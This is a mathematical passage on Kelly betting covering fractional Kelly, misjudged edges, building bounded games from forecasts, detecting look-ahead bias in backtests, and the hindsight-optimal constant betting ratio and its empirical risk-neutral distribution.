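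### What a smaller bet costs

Bettors who find the Kelly bet too large usually stake a fixed fraction $c$ of it, a practice they call fractional Kelly. The small-edge approximation gives the price of doing so. With $\mu$ for the mean of a move and $v$ for its mean square, it puts the Kelly bet at $\mu/v$, so a ratio of $c\mu/v$ gives

$$g \approx \frac{c\mu^2}{v} - \frac{c^2\mu^2}{2v} = (2c - c^2)\,\frac{\mu^2}{2v}.$$

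The last factor is the growth rate at full Kelly, so a bettor who stakes $c$ times the Kelly bet grows at $2c - c^2$ times that rate. This multiplier is three quarters at half Kelly and zero at double Kelly.

In return, the bettor's capital fluctuates less. Thorp approximates log capital by a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, with an average rise of $m$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$ per round. The chance that capital ever falls to a fraction $x$ of its starting value is then $x^{2m/\sigma^2}$. At a fraction $c$ of the Kelly bet, $m$ is the growth rate above and $\sigma^2$ is about $c^2\mu^2/v$, so

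$$P(\text{capital ever falls to } x) \approx x^{\,2/c-1}.$$

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever losing half the starting capital is one half. At half Kelly the exponent is 3, so the chance is one eighth.

| Fraction of Kelly bet | Share of growth kept, by the formula | Share kept with the $p = 0.6$ coin | Chance of ever falling to half the starting capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 43% | 0.8% |
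| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 94% | 31% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 0% | −12% | 100% |

The last column assumes independent rounds, a known and constant edge, bets that are small relative to capital, and play that never stops. For full Kelly, the probability of ever falling to half the starting capital is also at most one half in the round-by-round game, provided that the investor has the right distribution. The expected value of $1/K_n$ is 1, as in Harriet's case, and it cannot exceed 1 if he stops when his capital first reaches $x$ or less. Since $1/K_n$ is at least $1/x$ when he stops there, the probability that he ever reaches that level is at most $x$.

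These chances are for falls measured from the starting capital. Even at half Kelly, capital is certain to eventually fall by half from some later peak, because each new peak brings another opportunity for a large enough run of losses.

Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake, at odds from 1 to 1 up to 5 to 1. Over 1,000 runs with a starting capital of 1,000, the median final capital was 17,269 for full Kelly and 8,043 for half Kelly. Full Kelly multiplied the starting capital more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, and half Kelly did so in one. But full Kelly finished with no profit in 130 runs, compared with 46 for half Kelly, and its worst run ended with a capital of 18.

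### Misjudging the edge

The bettor in that simulation knew his edge exactly. An investor who overestimates his edge by a factor $k$ and stakes a fraction $c$ of the Kelly bet for his estimate is staking $ck$ times the correct Kelly bet. In the approximation, his capital grows only if $ck$ is below 2, so $k$ must be below 2 if he bets full Kelly and below 4 if he bets half Kelly.

The investor who mistakes the 0.6 coin for a 0.7 coin slowly loses money at full Kelly, but at half Kelly he would stake 0.2 of his capital and get the best possible growth. Someone who underestimates the coin at 0.55 and bets full Kelly stakes 0.1 and still gets 75 per cent of the best growth rate.

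Thorp acted on this asymmetry when he tested a sports betting system in 1994 with a bankroll of 50,000 dollars. He sized the bets by Kelly's rule but deliberately kept his estimates of the edge low. After 101 days the profit was 123,000 dollars, compared with an expected 89,000. He attributes the surplus at most partly to luck, because the low estimates also lowered the expected profit.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the right fraction from the size of the estimation error. Suppose that the moves have a mean square of 1, that true edges vary from one opportunity to the next around an average of 0 with variance $s^2$, and that each estimate adds an independent error with variance $\tau^2$. An investor who stakes a fraction $c$ of each estimated edge then has an average growth rate of

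$$c\,s^2 - \tfrac12 c^2(s^2+\tau^2), \qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad c = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

If errors are as large as the edges, the best fraction is one half and full Kelly yields no growth. This happens, for example, when edges of about 0.1 are each estimated from 100 coin tosses, which gives an error of about 0.1. According to the paper, this fraction applies to raw estimates. An investor who has already shrunk his estimates towards zero by the same factor has made the correction and should not halve the bet again for this reason.

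### Odds that change after the bet

Todd Proebsting, a computer scientist, sent Thorp a puzzle in which the Kelly bettor seems to ruin himself. An event has probability one half, and the market offers odds of 2 to 1, so the Kelly bet is a quarter of capital. Before the result is known, the odds improve to 5 to 1 and the investor may bet again. If he stakes a further fraction $f$ of his original capital, he will have $1.5 + 5f$ times that capital if he wins and $0.75 - f$ times if he loses. The expected logarithm is highest at $f = 0.225$, which brings his total stake to 47.5 per cent of his original capital. An investor who saw only the 5 to 1 offer would stake 40 per cent.

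If the odds keep doubling, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, the bettor stakes a quarter of his remaining money each time. After five offers he has staked 76 per cent of his capital on an event with a 50 per cent chance of happening, and with endless offers he would stake it all.

The problem is the first bet, which he placed as though the odds could not change. If he had known that odds of 5 to 1 would follow with probability one half, he would have done best to bet nothing at 2 to 1 and wait. When the second offer arrives, the ticket he bought for 0.25 sells for 0.125, so his capital has fallen to 0.875. If he sold the ticket and bet 40 per cent of that capital at the new odds, he would end with 2.625 or 0.525, the same as in the first calculation. So he is in effect making the ordinary Kelly bet on capital that the price change has reduced.

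The puzzle does not arise in the bounded forecasting game because the bettor sees each move before placing his next bet. A bettor who faces changing odds can get the same protection by revaluing his open bets at current prices and counting each price change as a move.

### How people bet on a 60 per cent coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin at even money. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that heads had a 60 per cent chance. Players could stake any part of their balance on either side. They would keep their final balance up to a limit of 250 dollars, which they learned of only when a winning bet would take them to it.

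Twenty-eight per cent of players went bust, which the experimenters defined as finishing with less than 2 dollars, and 21 per cent reached the limit or came close. The average payout was 91 dollars. Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single toss, and 41 bet on tails at least once. The average bet, 15 per cent of the balance, was sensible, but individual players switched between very small and very large bets. Quite a few thought it best to raise their stakes after losses. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those did poorly.

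Haghani and Dewey also simulated players who always bet the same fraction on heads. About 95 per cent of those betting 10, 15 or 20 per cent reached the limit, compared with about 70 per cent of those betting 5 or 40 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is consistent with about 300 tosses in the half hour, but the real players averaged 119, partly because some went bust or hit the limit early. By Thorp's Brownian approximation, a player who always bet 20 per cent would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching the limit in 119 tosses, which is still more than three times the real players' success rate.

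The experiment is a weaker test of Kelly's rule itself. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that the payout limit changes the optimal strategy, and that players almost certainly had wealth beyond the 25 dollars, so a player could reasonably take more risk than the logarithm of the balance suggests. Neither point justifies betting on tails.

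## Turning a forecast into a bounded game

Haghani and Dewey gave their players a ready-made game with two outcomes, even-money payoffs and a stated probability. Someone who wants to bet against a weather forecast, a claimed click rate or a share price has to build the game first. He must turn each outcome into a move of limited size and work out which betting ratios are safe, using only information available when he places the bet.

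### Subtracting the forecast

Suppose an outcome $y$ lies between 0 and 1, and the forecaster names a price $m$ for it, also between 0 and 1. The outcome may be an event, with $y=1$ if it happens and $y=0$ if not, or a quantity such as the share of a hospital's beds in use. A ticket costs $m$ and pays $y$, so the move is

$$x = y - m.$$

As in the original game, the capital factor, now $1+\alpha(y-m)$, is smallest at one of the two extreme outcomes. If $y=0$ the factor is $1-\alpha m$, which stays at or above 0 when $\alpha \le 1/m$. If $y=1$ it is $1+\alpha(1-m)$, which requires $\alpha \ge -1/(1-m)$. The allowed range is therefore

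$$-\frac{1}{1-m} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac1m.$$

At the upper end, the investor spends all his capital on tickets. At the lower end, he sells so many that he would lose all his capital if the outcome were 1.

With $m=0.2$, the ratio can range from −1.25 to 5. At a ratio of 5, an outcome of 1 multiplies capital by 5, an outcome of 0.5 multiplies it by 2.5, and an outcome of 0 reduces it to zero. At −1.25, an outcome of 0 increases capital by a quarter and an outcome of 1 reduces it to zero. Halving both limits, to −0.625 and 2.5, ensures that an investor never loses more than half his capital in a round. If the forecaster names a price of 0, tickets are free and the ratio has no upper limit.

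For outcomes between other limits $a$ and $b$, the same argument gives a range from $-1/(b-m)$ to $1/(m-a)$. In Miyabe and Takemura's version of the game, outcomes lie between $-C$ and $C$, so the range is from $-1/(C-m)$ to $1/(C+m)$. With $C=1$ and $m=0$, this is the familiar range from −1 to 1.

Some papers reverse the sign. Agrawal and Ramdas multiply capital by $1-\lambda(y-m)$, so a positive $\lambda$ is a bet on low outcomes and the range is from $-1/m$ to $1/(1-m)$. With $m=0.2$, a ratio of 3 carried over from the other convention can lead to debt, because an outcome of 1 multiplies capital by $1-3\times0.8=-1.4$. A ratio of 1 can't cause debt under either convention, so the mistake is harder to notice, but an outcome of 1 then multiplies capital by 0.2 instead of 1.8. A reader can find out which convention a paper uses by putting a small positive ratio and $y=1$ into its formula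 and checking whether capital rises.

### Forecasts that change from round to round

A weather forecaster might put the chance of rain at 0.2 on Monday, 0.5 on Tuesday and 0.9 on Wednesday. The allowed ranges are then −1.25 to 5, −2 to 2, and −10 to 1.11. A ratio of 3 is safe on Monday but could put the investor in debt on the other two days. Only ratios between −1.25 and 1.11 are safe on all three. The investor does not know the later limits in advance, but ratios from −1 to 1 are always allowed, because neither $m$ nor $1-m$ can exceed 1.

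Even a single fixed claim can produce changing forecasts. Suppose a supplier claims that 20 of the 100 parts in a crate are defective, and an inspector draws parts at random without putting them back. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives the forecast that the claim implies for draw $n$ from $N$ parts:

$$m_n = \frac{Nm - (y_1+\cdots+y_{n-1})}{N-n+1}.$$

If the first 50 parts include 15 defective ones, 5 should remain among the other 50. The forecast then drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the upper limit on the ratio rises from 5 to 10.

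To make "the same bet" every round, the investor must hold some quantity constant whatever the forecast. Each choice of quantity amounts to a different opinion about how the forecaster errs. By Kelly's formula for a ticket, a ratio of $\alpha$ is the Kelly bet of someone who believes that the probability is $m+\alpha m(1-m)$. The table gives the ratio for each forecast, with this implied probability in brackets.

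| Quantity held constant | Forecast 0.2 | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting ratio, at 0.5 | 0.50 (0.28) | 0.50 (0.63) | 0.50 (0.95) |
| Share of capital spent on tickets, at 0.2 | 1.00 (0.36) | 0.40 (0.60) | 0.22 (0.92) |
| Factor applied to the forecaster's odds, at 2 | 0.83 (0.33) | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.53 (0.95) |
| Investor's own probability, at 0.6 | 2.50 (0.60) | 0.40 (0.60) | −3.33 (0.60) |

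In the first row, the simplest, the moves $y-m$ always lie between −1 and 1, so an investor who keeps his ratio in that range is playing the original game. *Protected probabilistic classification* (Vovk, Petej and Gammerman, 2021) uses this family to correct the forecasts of a trained prediction model. It replaces a forecast $p$ by $p+\theta p(1-p)$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and betting on the corrected forecast multiplies capital by exactly $1+\theta(y-p)$. The correction is largest at $p=0.5$ and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

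This choice rules out large bets at extreme prices. If a website's claimed click rate is 3 per cent and the true rate is 10 per cent, the Kelly bet is 2.41 tickets per unit of capital. If an investor caps his ratio at 1, his log capital grows by an average of 0.040 per visitor instead of 0.053. When the forecast never changes, he has no reason to accept the cap.

The second row follows a formula from election audits that *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* traces to Harold Kaplan. Each bet multiplies capital by $1+\gamma(y/m-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the share of capital spent on tickets, from 0 to 1. This formula covers only bets on high outcomes; bets on low outcomes use $1-y$ and $1-m$ in place of $y$ and $m$. The third row, which Vovk and colleagues take from the statistician David Cox, suits a forecaster whose forecasts are too low at every level. It never breaks the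 ban on debt, because the implied probability stays between 0 and 1.

*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (Ryu and Wornell, 2024) describes the scale used in the last row of the table. As in Kelly's races, the investor spends his whole capital, a share $b$ on tickets for the event and the rest on tickets against it. This is the Kelly bet for someone who believes the event has probability $b$. Any $b$ from 0 to 1 is safe at every price. Holding $b$ constant works well against a fixed claim, but it ignores what the forecaster knows about individual days. In the table, this investor bets heavily against rain on the day when the forecaster is most confident that it will rain.

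Another solution is to cap the ratio separately in each round. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* splits capital into one account that bets on high outcomes and another that bets on low ones. It caps the first account's ratio at $c/m$ and the second's at $c/(1-m)$, and suggests a $c$ of 1/2 or 3/4. Each account can then lose at most the fraction $c$ of its capital in any round.

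### Outcomes without a natural limit

A share can lose at most 100 per cent of its value in a day, but its possible gain has no fixed limit. If the ratio is the fraction of capital invested in the share, only ratios from 0 to 1 rule out ending in debt. Any short position, a bet on a fall, can end in debt if the price rises far enough. To get a game with moves between −1 and 1, researchers divide returns by a scale $c$. A ratio of $\alpha$ in the rescaled game then means a position worth $\alpha/c$ times capital. If $c$ is 5 per cent, a ratio of 0.3 means a position worth six times capital.

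Kumon and colleagues took daily closing prices on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2000 to March 2006, 1,536 days in all. They converted each return $s_t$ to

$$z_t = \frac{2s_t - s_{\max} - s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest returns of the entire period. They then subtracted a forecast, roughly the average of $z_t$ over the first 17 or 25 per cent of days, and started betting after those days. The forecast comes almost entirely from the past, but the scale does not. An investor in 2001 could not have known the worst day of the next five years.

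The subtraction also means that the capital would differ from the profit on a real shareholding. In this game, a bet on a rise pays the share's return minus its average return in the opening period, while someone who holds the share receives the whole return. The capital therefore measures how well the investor exploits a change in the average return.

Adachi and Takemura avoided the first problem in their stock experiment. They divided each share's daily movements over a 300-day betting period, starting in March 2007, by its largest absolute daily movement in the 300 trading days up to February 2007. They set results above 1 to 1 and results below −1 to −1. An investor could have computed this scale before betting began. In their simulations, though, they divided each artificial series by its overall maximum, which has the same fault as using the whole sample.

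Clipping keeps the recorded capital positive, but it does not protect real money. Suppose the share falls 20 per cent for the investor with a scale of 5 per cent and a ratio of 0.3. The rescaled move is −4, which is clipped to −1, so the recorded loss is 30 per cent of his capital. But his position is six times his capital, so he actually loses 120 per cent of it and is in debt.

Kumon and colleagues also describe a way to limit moves without looking ahead. The investor waits until the price has risen or fallen by a chosen fraction $\delta$, then closes the round and places a new bet. For a single share, this makes every move $\delta$ or $-\delta$, so the game is coin tossing. The method relies on prices moving continuously. A price that jumps overnight can skip past $\delta$, again exposing the investor to a larger loss than he planned for.

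### Finding a look-ahead in a record

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) defines look-ahead bias as the use of information not available at decision time. It is a form of leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found that leakage affected 294 papers across 17 fields. Their classification has a separate category for preprocessing training and test data together, such as scaling by the whole sample.

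An auditor can test whether earlier bets depend on later data by deleting the later data and recomputing the bets, which should not change. Suppose a share returns +1, −1, +2, −2 and +1 per cent on five days, and −8 per cent on the sixth. Under the formula of Kumon and colleagues, a ratio of 0.4 on the first day is a position of 8 times capital. Without the sixth day, the same ratio is a position of 20 times capital, so the size of the first bet depends on a crash five days later. On the sixth day, a position of 8 times capital loses 64 per cent of capital, and one of 20 times loses 160 per cent.

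The fault can also show in the rescaled moves. If the largest is exactly 1, the smallest is exactly −1 and no other move reaches either limit, the scale probably came from the same data. A scale taken from an earlier period usually leaves the moves short of the limits or puts several of them at −1 or 1.

The leak does less harm than the example suggests to an investor who chooses his ratio from past moves. If the scale doubles, the moves halve and the ratio that would have worked best on them doubles, so his position stays the same. The leak still affects him through the limits on the ratio and through the training moves, a few imaginary moves that Kumon and colleagues place before round 1 to keep early bets small. For a single share these are −1 and 1, which correspond to the worst and best returns of the whole six years, so the investor starts out as cautious as if he had already seen both.

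Trying out several scales can let future outcomes influence the bets. Adachi and Takemura tested scaling periods of various lengths and chose a fairly short one so that the investor's capital would not stay almost constant. If they judged this by capital in the betting period, they tuned the scale on the outcomes they were betting on. Rerunning the final program on shortened data would not reveal this, because they chose the length outside the program.

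Recent work builds checks for the use of future information into the test. *Hybrid Neural-Classical Correction for Frozen Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) computes each share's scale from training dates only. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading by language models, recommends checking whether performance drops once strict time limits apply. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) uses programs to examine the data and trading simulations that AI agents build, and fails any run that uses information before it was available. If a language model chooses the bets, its training data may already contain the outcomes. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* points out that inspecting the code cannot rule this out, so it is safer to test on outcomes from after the model was trained.

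### Costs, selling and a checklist

Neither stock experiment subtracts trading costs. If each ticket costs an extra $\kappa$ to buy or sell, the investor in effect buys at $m+\kappa$ and sells at $m-\kappa$. With $m=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the allowed range shrinks slightly, to between −1.23 and 4.76. A Kelly bettor whose own probability lies between 0.19 and 0.21 should not bet.

An investor in shares pays trading costs because he has to trade after every price move to restore his ratio. If he holds 8 times his capital in a share and it rises 1 per cent, he must buy more shares worth 56 per cent of his original capital. If trading costs 0.1 per cent of the amount traded and the share moves 1 per cent a day, he loses about 13 per cent of his capital to costs over 250 trading days.

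Before betting, or when judging somebody else's record, it is worth going through these points:

- Write down the limits on the outcome and the reason the market cannot exceed them. If it can, work out what the largest plausible breach would cost.
- Fix the forecast before the bet, compute the allowed range from it, and check the sign convention with an outcome of 1.
- If forecasts vary, state which quantity stays constant.
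- Choose the scale from earlier data, and keep a list of every scale tried.
- Compute capital from the actual outcomes, including any that lie beyond the clipping limits.
- Subtract trading costs in every round.
- If the investor cannot sell, set the lower end of the range to 0. If he can buy tickets on the opposite outcome instead, use their real price, which may be more than $1-m$.
- Delete the last part of the data, rerun the calculation, and confirm that the earlier bets have not changed.

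## Finding the best constant ratio in hindsight

The last check on that list rules out any bet computed from the whole record. One such bet is still worth working out afterwards, because it gives a standard for judging the others. The hindsight ratio is the constant betting ratio that would have produced the largest capital on the first $N$ moves:

$$\alpha^*_N = \arg\max_{-1\le\alpha\le 1} L_N(\alpha), \qquad L_N(\alpha) = \sum_{n=1}^N \log(1+\alpha x_n).$$

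The "arg max" is the value of $\alpha$ at which the sum is largest. The hindsight capital $\bar K_N$ is the capital that this ratio would have earned. An investor's regret is $\log\bar K_N - \log K_N$, which is how far his log capital falls short of the best constant bettor's.

An investor who varies his ratio can beat this standard. If the market alternates between 1 and −1, every nonzero constant ratio loses money over each pair of moves, so the hindsight ratio after an even number of rounds is 0 and the hindsight capital is 1. An investor who happened to switch sides with the market every round would have made large gains, and his regret would be negative. The best changing bets would be a useless standard, though, because in coin tossing they double capital every round and nobody can stay close to that.

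### The shape of the sum

The slope of $L_N$ and the rate at which the slope changes are

$$L_N'(\alpha) = \sum_{n=1}^N \frac{x_n}{1+\alpha x_n}, \qquad L_N''(\alpha) = -\sum_{n=1}^N \frac{x_n^2}{(1+\alpha x_n)^2}.$$

The second expression is negative unless every move is 0, so $L_N$, like Kelly's $g$, is concave and has a single peak.

At $\alpha=0$ the slope equals $s_N$, so the hindsight ratio has the same sign as the sum of the moves. If the moves sum to 0, as 0.5, 0.5 and −1 do, no constant ratio would have made a profit. The hindsight capital is never below 1, because a ratio of 0 leaves the capital at 1.

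Sometimes the slope is still positive at $\alpha=1$, and the best allowed ratio is then 1. Since $x/(1+x) = 1 - 1/(1+x)$, this happens when

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{1}{1+x_n} \le 1.$$

For outcomes between 0 and 1 with a fixed forecast $m$, the largest allowed ratio is $1/m$, and capital peaks there only if the average of $m/y_n$ is at most 1. This condition restates one in *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Finite Support Models in the Multiarmed Bandit* by Honda and Takemura (2009). In coin tossing, the peak lies at an edge of the allowed range only if every toss came out the same.

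With moves of other sizes, the best ratio can be 1 despite a heavy loss. Take nine moves of 1 and one of −0.8. The average of $1/(1+x_n)$ is $(9\times0.5+5)/10 = 0.95$. Because this is below 1, it would have been best to stake everything in every round, which turns 1 into $2^9\times0.2 = 102.4$. A ratio of 0.9 gives 90.4.

### Bisection and Newton's method

Inside the range, the peak is where the slope is 0. For the moves 1, −0.5 and 0.2, that means

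$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha} - \frac{0.5}{1-0.5\alpha} + \frac{0.2}{1+0.2\alpha} = 0.$$

Clearing the fractions gives $3\alpha^2+8\alpha-7=0$, so $\alpha^*_3 \approx 0.694$ and the hindsight capital is $1.694\times0.653\times1.139\approx1.260$. Each further distinct move raises the degree of the equation by one, so the equation for a longer record must be solved numerically.

Bisection uses only the sign of the slope. In the example the slope is 0.7 at $\alpha=0$ and −0.333 at $\alpha=1$, so the peak lies between them. The investor tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the peak, and repeats:

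| Ratio tried | Slope | The peak is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.182 | higher |
| 0.75 | −0.055 | lower |
| 0.625 | 0.066 | higher |
| 0.6875 | 0.007 | higher |
| 0.71875 | −0.024 | lower |

Five trials place the ratio between 0.6875 and 0.719. Twenty narrow the interval to about a millionth.

Newton's method also uses the curvature. From a current guess $\alpha$ it moves to

$$\alpha + \frac{\sum x_n/(1+\alpha x_n)}{\sum x_n^2/(1+\alpha x_n)^2}.$$

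Starting from 0, it gives 0.543, then 0.697, then 0.6943, which is correct to four decimals. Honda and Takemura recommend it for a problem of this form that they must solve in every round. An earlier solution is a good starting point, because one more move usually changes the answer only a little.

Newton's method can jump out of the allowed range. With nine moves of 0.5 and one of −1, the first step from 0 goes to 1.08, where the loss would put the investor in debt. The best ratio is 0.7. A safe program keeps an interval that contains the best ratio, as bisection does, and halves it whenever a Newton step would leave it.

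### The quadratic shortcut

That first step from 0 is the small-edge approximation to the Kelly bet, computed from the observed moves:

$$\alpha = \frac{s_N}{V_N}.$$

Kumon and Takemura start from this shortcut, which is exact in coin tossing. In the running example of five heads and one tail, it gives $4/6 = 2/3$, and the hindsight capital is $(5/3)^5\times\frac13\approx4.29$. On the moves 1, −0.5 and 0.2, it gives $0.7/1.29\approx0.543$ and a capital of 1.246. This ratio is a fifth below the best one, but the capital is only 1 per cent below the maximum, because the capital curve is nearly flat around its peak.

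Kumon and colleagues derive an exact counterpart. Any number $x$ equals $x/(1+\alpha x) + \alpha x^2/(1+\alpha x)$. Summing over the moves at an interior peak makes the first part vanish, which leaves

$$\alpha^*_N = \frac{s_N}{\sum x_n^2/(1+\alpha^*_Nx_n)}.$$

The formula has $\alpha^*_N$ on both sides, so it doesn't solve the problem, but it explains the shortcut's errors. For a positive ratio, the exact denominator gives less weight to gains and more to losses than $V_N$ does. The shortcut's ratio is therefore too small if the largest moves were gains, as in the three-move example, and too large if they were losses.

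Agrawal and Ramdas prove bounds that show when the shortcut is reliable. Restated for moves between −1 and 1, the bounds imply that the peak can lie at the edge only if the shortcut gives a ratio of at least 0.25 in absolute value. If the shortcut gives 0.05, the exact ratio is between 0.045 and 0.056.

One of their proofs also contains a more cautious shortcut, $s_N/(V_N+|s_N|)$. It always lies inside the allowed range and guarantees a log capital of at least $|s_N| - V_N\log(1+|s_N|/V_N)$. An auditor who knows only the two totals can therefore calculate a lower bound on the hindsight capital. The table compares the ratios on three records, with the resulting capital in brackets.

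| Moves | Exact ratio | Quadratic shortcut | Cautious shortcut | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1, one of −1 | 0.667 (4.29) | 0.667 (4.29) | 0.400 (3.23) | 0.667 (4.29) |
| 1, −0.5, 0.2 | 0.694 (1.260) | 0.543 (1.246) | 0.352 (1.192) | 0.233 (1.140) |
| Nine of 0.5, one of −1 | 0.700 (4.47) | 1.077 (debt) | 0.519 (3.83) | 0.350 (2.77) |

On the third record, the quadratic shortcut gives a ratio that would have put the investor in debt on the same moves he used to compute it.

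The average move, in the last column, never exceeds the hindsight ratio in absolute value. The two are equal when all moves are 1 or −1, the most volatile moves possible for a given average. Smaller moves allow a larger bet, and the gap can be large. Suppose the market plays 0.1 and −0.05 a hundred times each. A constant ratio equal to the average, 0.025, increases capital by 13 per cent in total, while the hindsight ratio is 1 and multiplies capital by 82.

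Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, point out that the known guarantees for many coin-betting algorithms measure regret against the average move. When moves can be of any size, such a guarantee gives little information about how close an algorithm comes to the best constant ratio.

### Kelly's problem on the observed record

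Dividing $L_N$ by $N$ turns the sum into an average over the observed moves:

$$\frac{L_N(\alpha)}{N} = E_{g_N}[\log(1+\alpha x)],$$

where $g_N$ is the observed distribution, which gives each move the share of rounds in which it occurred. This is Kelly's expected log gain, with the observed frequencies in place of his known distribution $Q$. The hindsight ratio is therefore the Kelly bet of someone who believes that the moves come from $g_N$, and setting the slope to zero reproduces Kelly's first-order condition.

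The formulas for two outcomes also apply here, with $p$ replaced by the share of rounds in which the event happened. If 50 of the first 1,000 visitors click on the advertisement with the claimed rate of 3 per cent, the hindsight ratio is 0.69, the same as someone who believed the rate was 5 per cent would have used. Betting at this ratio would have multiplied capital by about 314.

### Reweighting the moves to mean zero

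Dividing the probabilities in Kelly's $Q$ by $1+\alpha^*x$ produced a fair distribution. Kumon and colleagues do the same to the record, giving each of the $N$ observed moves a new weight,

$$w_n = \frac{1}{N(1+\alpha^*_Nx_n)}.$$

Suppose the peak lies inside the allowed range, so that $\sum x_n/(1+\alpha^*_Nx_n) = 0$. Dividing this equation by $N$ gives $\sum w_nx_n = 0$. The weights also add up to 1, because

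$$1 = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{1+\alpha^*_Nx_n}{1+\alpha^*_Nx_n} = \sum_{n=1}^N w_n + \alpha^*_N\sum_{n=1}^N w_nx_n = \sum_{n=1}^N w_n.$$

So the weights form a probability distribution with mean 0, which Kumon and colleagues call the empirical risk neutral distribution and write as $g_N^*$. For the three-move example the weights are:

| Move | Observed share | Factor at the ratio 0.694 | New weight |
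|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 1.6943 | 0.1967 |
| −0.5 | 0.3333 | 0.6529 | 0.5106 |
| 0.2 | 0.3333 | 1.1389 | 0.2927 |

The loss now has slightly more than half the total weight, just enough to cancel the two gains. In the running example, the weight on heads falls from 5/6 to 1/2, which gives a fair coin.

Dividing a move's observed share by its new weight gives back the factor $1+\alpha^*_Nx$ by which that move multiplies capital. Taking logarithms and adding up over the rounds yields the identity

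$$\log\bar K_N = N\sum_x g_N(x)\log\frac{g_N(x)}{g^*_N(x)} = N\,D(g_N\,\|\,g_N^*).$$

In the three-move example the divergence is 0.0770, and three times that is 0.231, the logarithm of 1.260. (Kumon and colleagues include their imaginary training moves in the sum and in the number of rounds, which also keeps their peak away from the edge.)

Without the logarithm, the hindsight capital is the probability of the observed moves under $g_N$ divided by their probability under $g_N^*$, just as the Kelly bettor's capital in coin tossing was a ratio of two probabilities. For the running example, it is $(5/6)^5(1/6)$ divided by $(1/2)^6$, which is again 4.29.

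### The smallest divergence from any fair distribution

No other fair distribution comes closer to the record. The argument that limits Kelly's growth rate works with the observed frequencies too: for any allowed ratio and any distribution $P$ with mean 0, the average log gain on the record is at most $D(g_N\,\|\,P)$. The reweighted distribution reaches that limit. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a fixed forecast $m$, the result is

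$$\max_{\alpha}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\bigl(1+\alpha(y_n-m)\bigr) = \min_{P}\ D(g_N\,\|\,P),$$

where $\alpha$ runs over the allowed range and $P$ over all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean $m$. Honda and Takemura, in *An Asymptotically Optimal Bandit Algorithm for Bounded Support Models*, published in 2010, prove the one-sided form, in which $P$ may have any mean of at least $m$ and the bettor may bet only on low outcomes. Agrawal and Ramdas state the version with both sides.

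The equation replaces a search over all bounded distributions with a search for a single number. It also holds when the peak is at the edge and the weights $w_n$ add up to less than 1. Honda and Takemura show that the missing weight then goes to the most extreme outcome. In the record with nine moves of 1 and one of −0.8, the weights are 0.45 for the gains and 0.5 for the loss. The missing 0.05 goes to a move of −1, which makes the mean $0.45-0.4-0.05=0$. The closest fair distribution includes a move that never occurred, and the identity still gives the correct capital of 102.4.

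Honda and Takemura use the divergence in the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses which of several slot machines to play next. It measures how strongly a machine's past payoffs count against its being as good as the best machine so far, the leader. In their earlier policy, the gambler picks each machine with a probability proportional to $e^{-ND}$, where $N$ is the number of times he has played it and $D$ is the smallest divergence. That weight is 1 divided by a hindsight capital. If the best constant bet against "this machine pays as well as the leader" would have multiplied capital by 100, the machine gets a hundredth of the leader's weight.

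### Why nobody can bet the hindsight ratio

The investor would have to know every later move to use the hindsight ratio in round 1. After moves of 1 and −0.5, the best constant ratio is 0.5. A third move of 0.2 raises it to 0.694, while a third move of −0.2 lowers it to 0.268. Kumon and colleagues contrast the hindsight strategy with a "realizable" one, which in each round bets the ratio that was best up to the previous round.

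Hindsight gives a large advantage even in a fair game. In two tosses of a fair coin, two heads or two tails give a hindsight capital of 4, and one of each gives 1. The average over the four possible sequences is 2.5, whereas an investor who must choose each bet before the toss averages exactly 1. Agrawal and Ramdas note that in a fair game the hindsight log capital is roughly $s_N^2/(2V_N)$, which keeps returning to values near $\log\log V_N$ as long as the squared variation grows without limit. So the hindsight capital eventually exceeds any given level even if the forecaster is right.

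When the number of coin tosses is known in advance, the regret an investor must accept can be calculated exactly, a result Orabona and Jun credit to a 1987 paper by Shtar'kov. Over the 64 possible sequences of six tosses, the hindsight capital averages 3.77. Every strategy that bets without hindsight averages 1, so none can finish with more than $1/3.77$ of the hindsight capital on every sequence. One strategy finishes with exactly that fraction on all of them. After each toss, its capital equals the average hindsight capital over all possible outcomes of the remaining tosses, divided by 3.77. Its regret is always $\log3.77\approx1.33$. On five heads and one tail it finishes with 1.14 instead of 4.29, and on three heads and three tails with 0.26 instead of 1. The investor must know before the first toss that there will be six.

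## Betting each round the ratio that was best so far

Unlike Shtar'kov's strategy, the realizable rule of Kumon and colleagues works without knowing the number of rounds in advance. In each round, the investor bets the ratio that was best up to the round before:

$$\alpha_n = \alpha^*_{n-1}.$$

The sequential optimising strategy, or SOS, bets in each round the ratio that was best over the previous rounds. If the best ratio changes little from one round to the next, a bet that is one round out of date should do almost as well as an up-to-date one.

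### Ruin after a single gain

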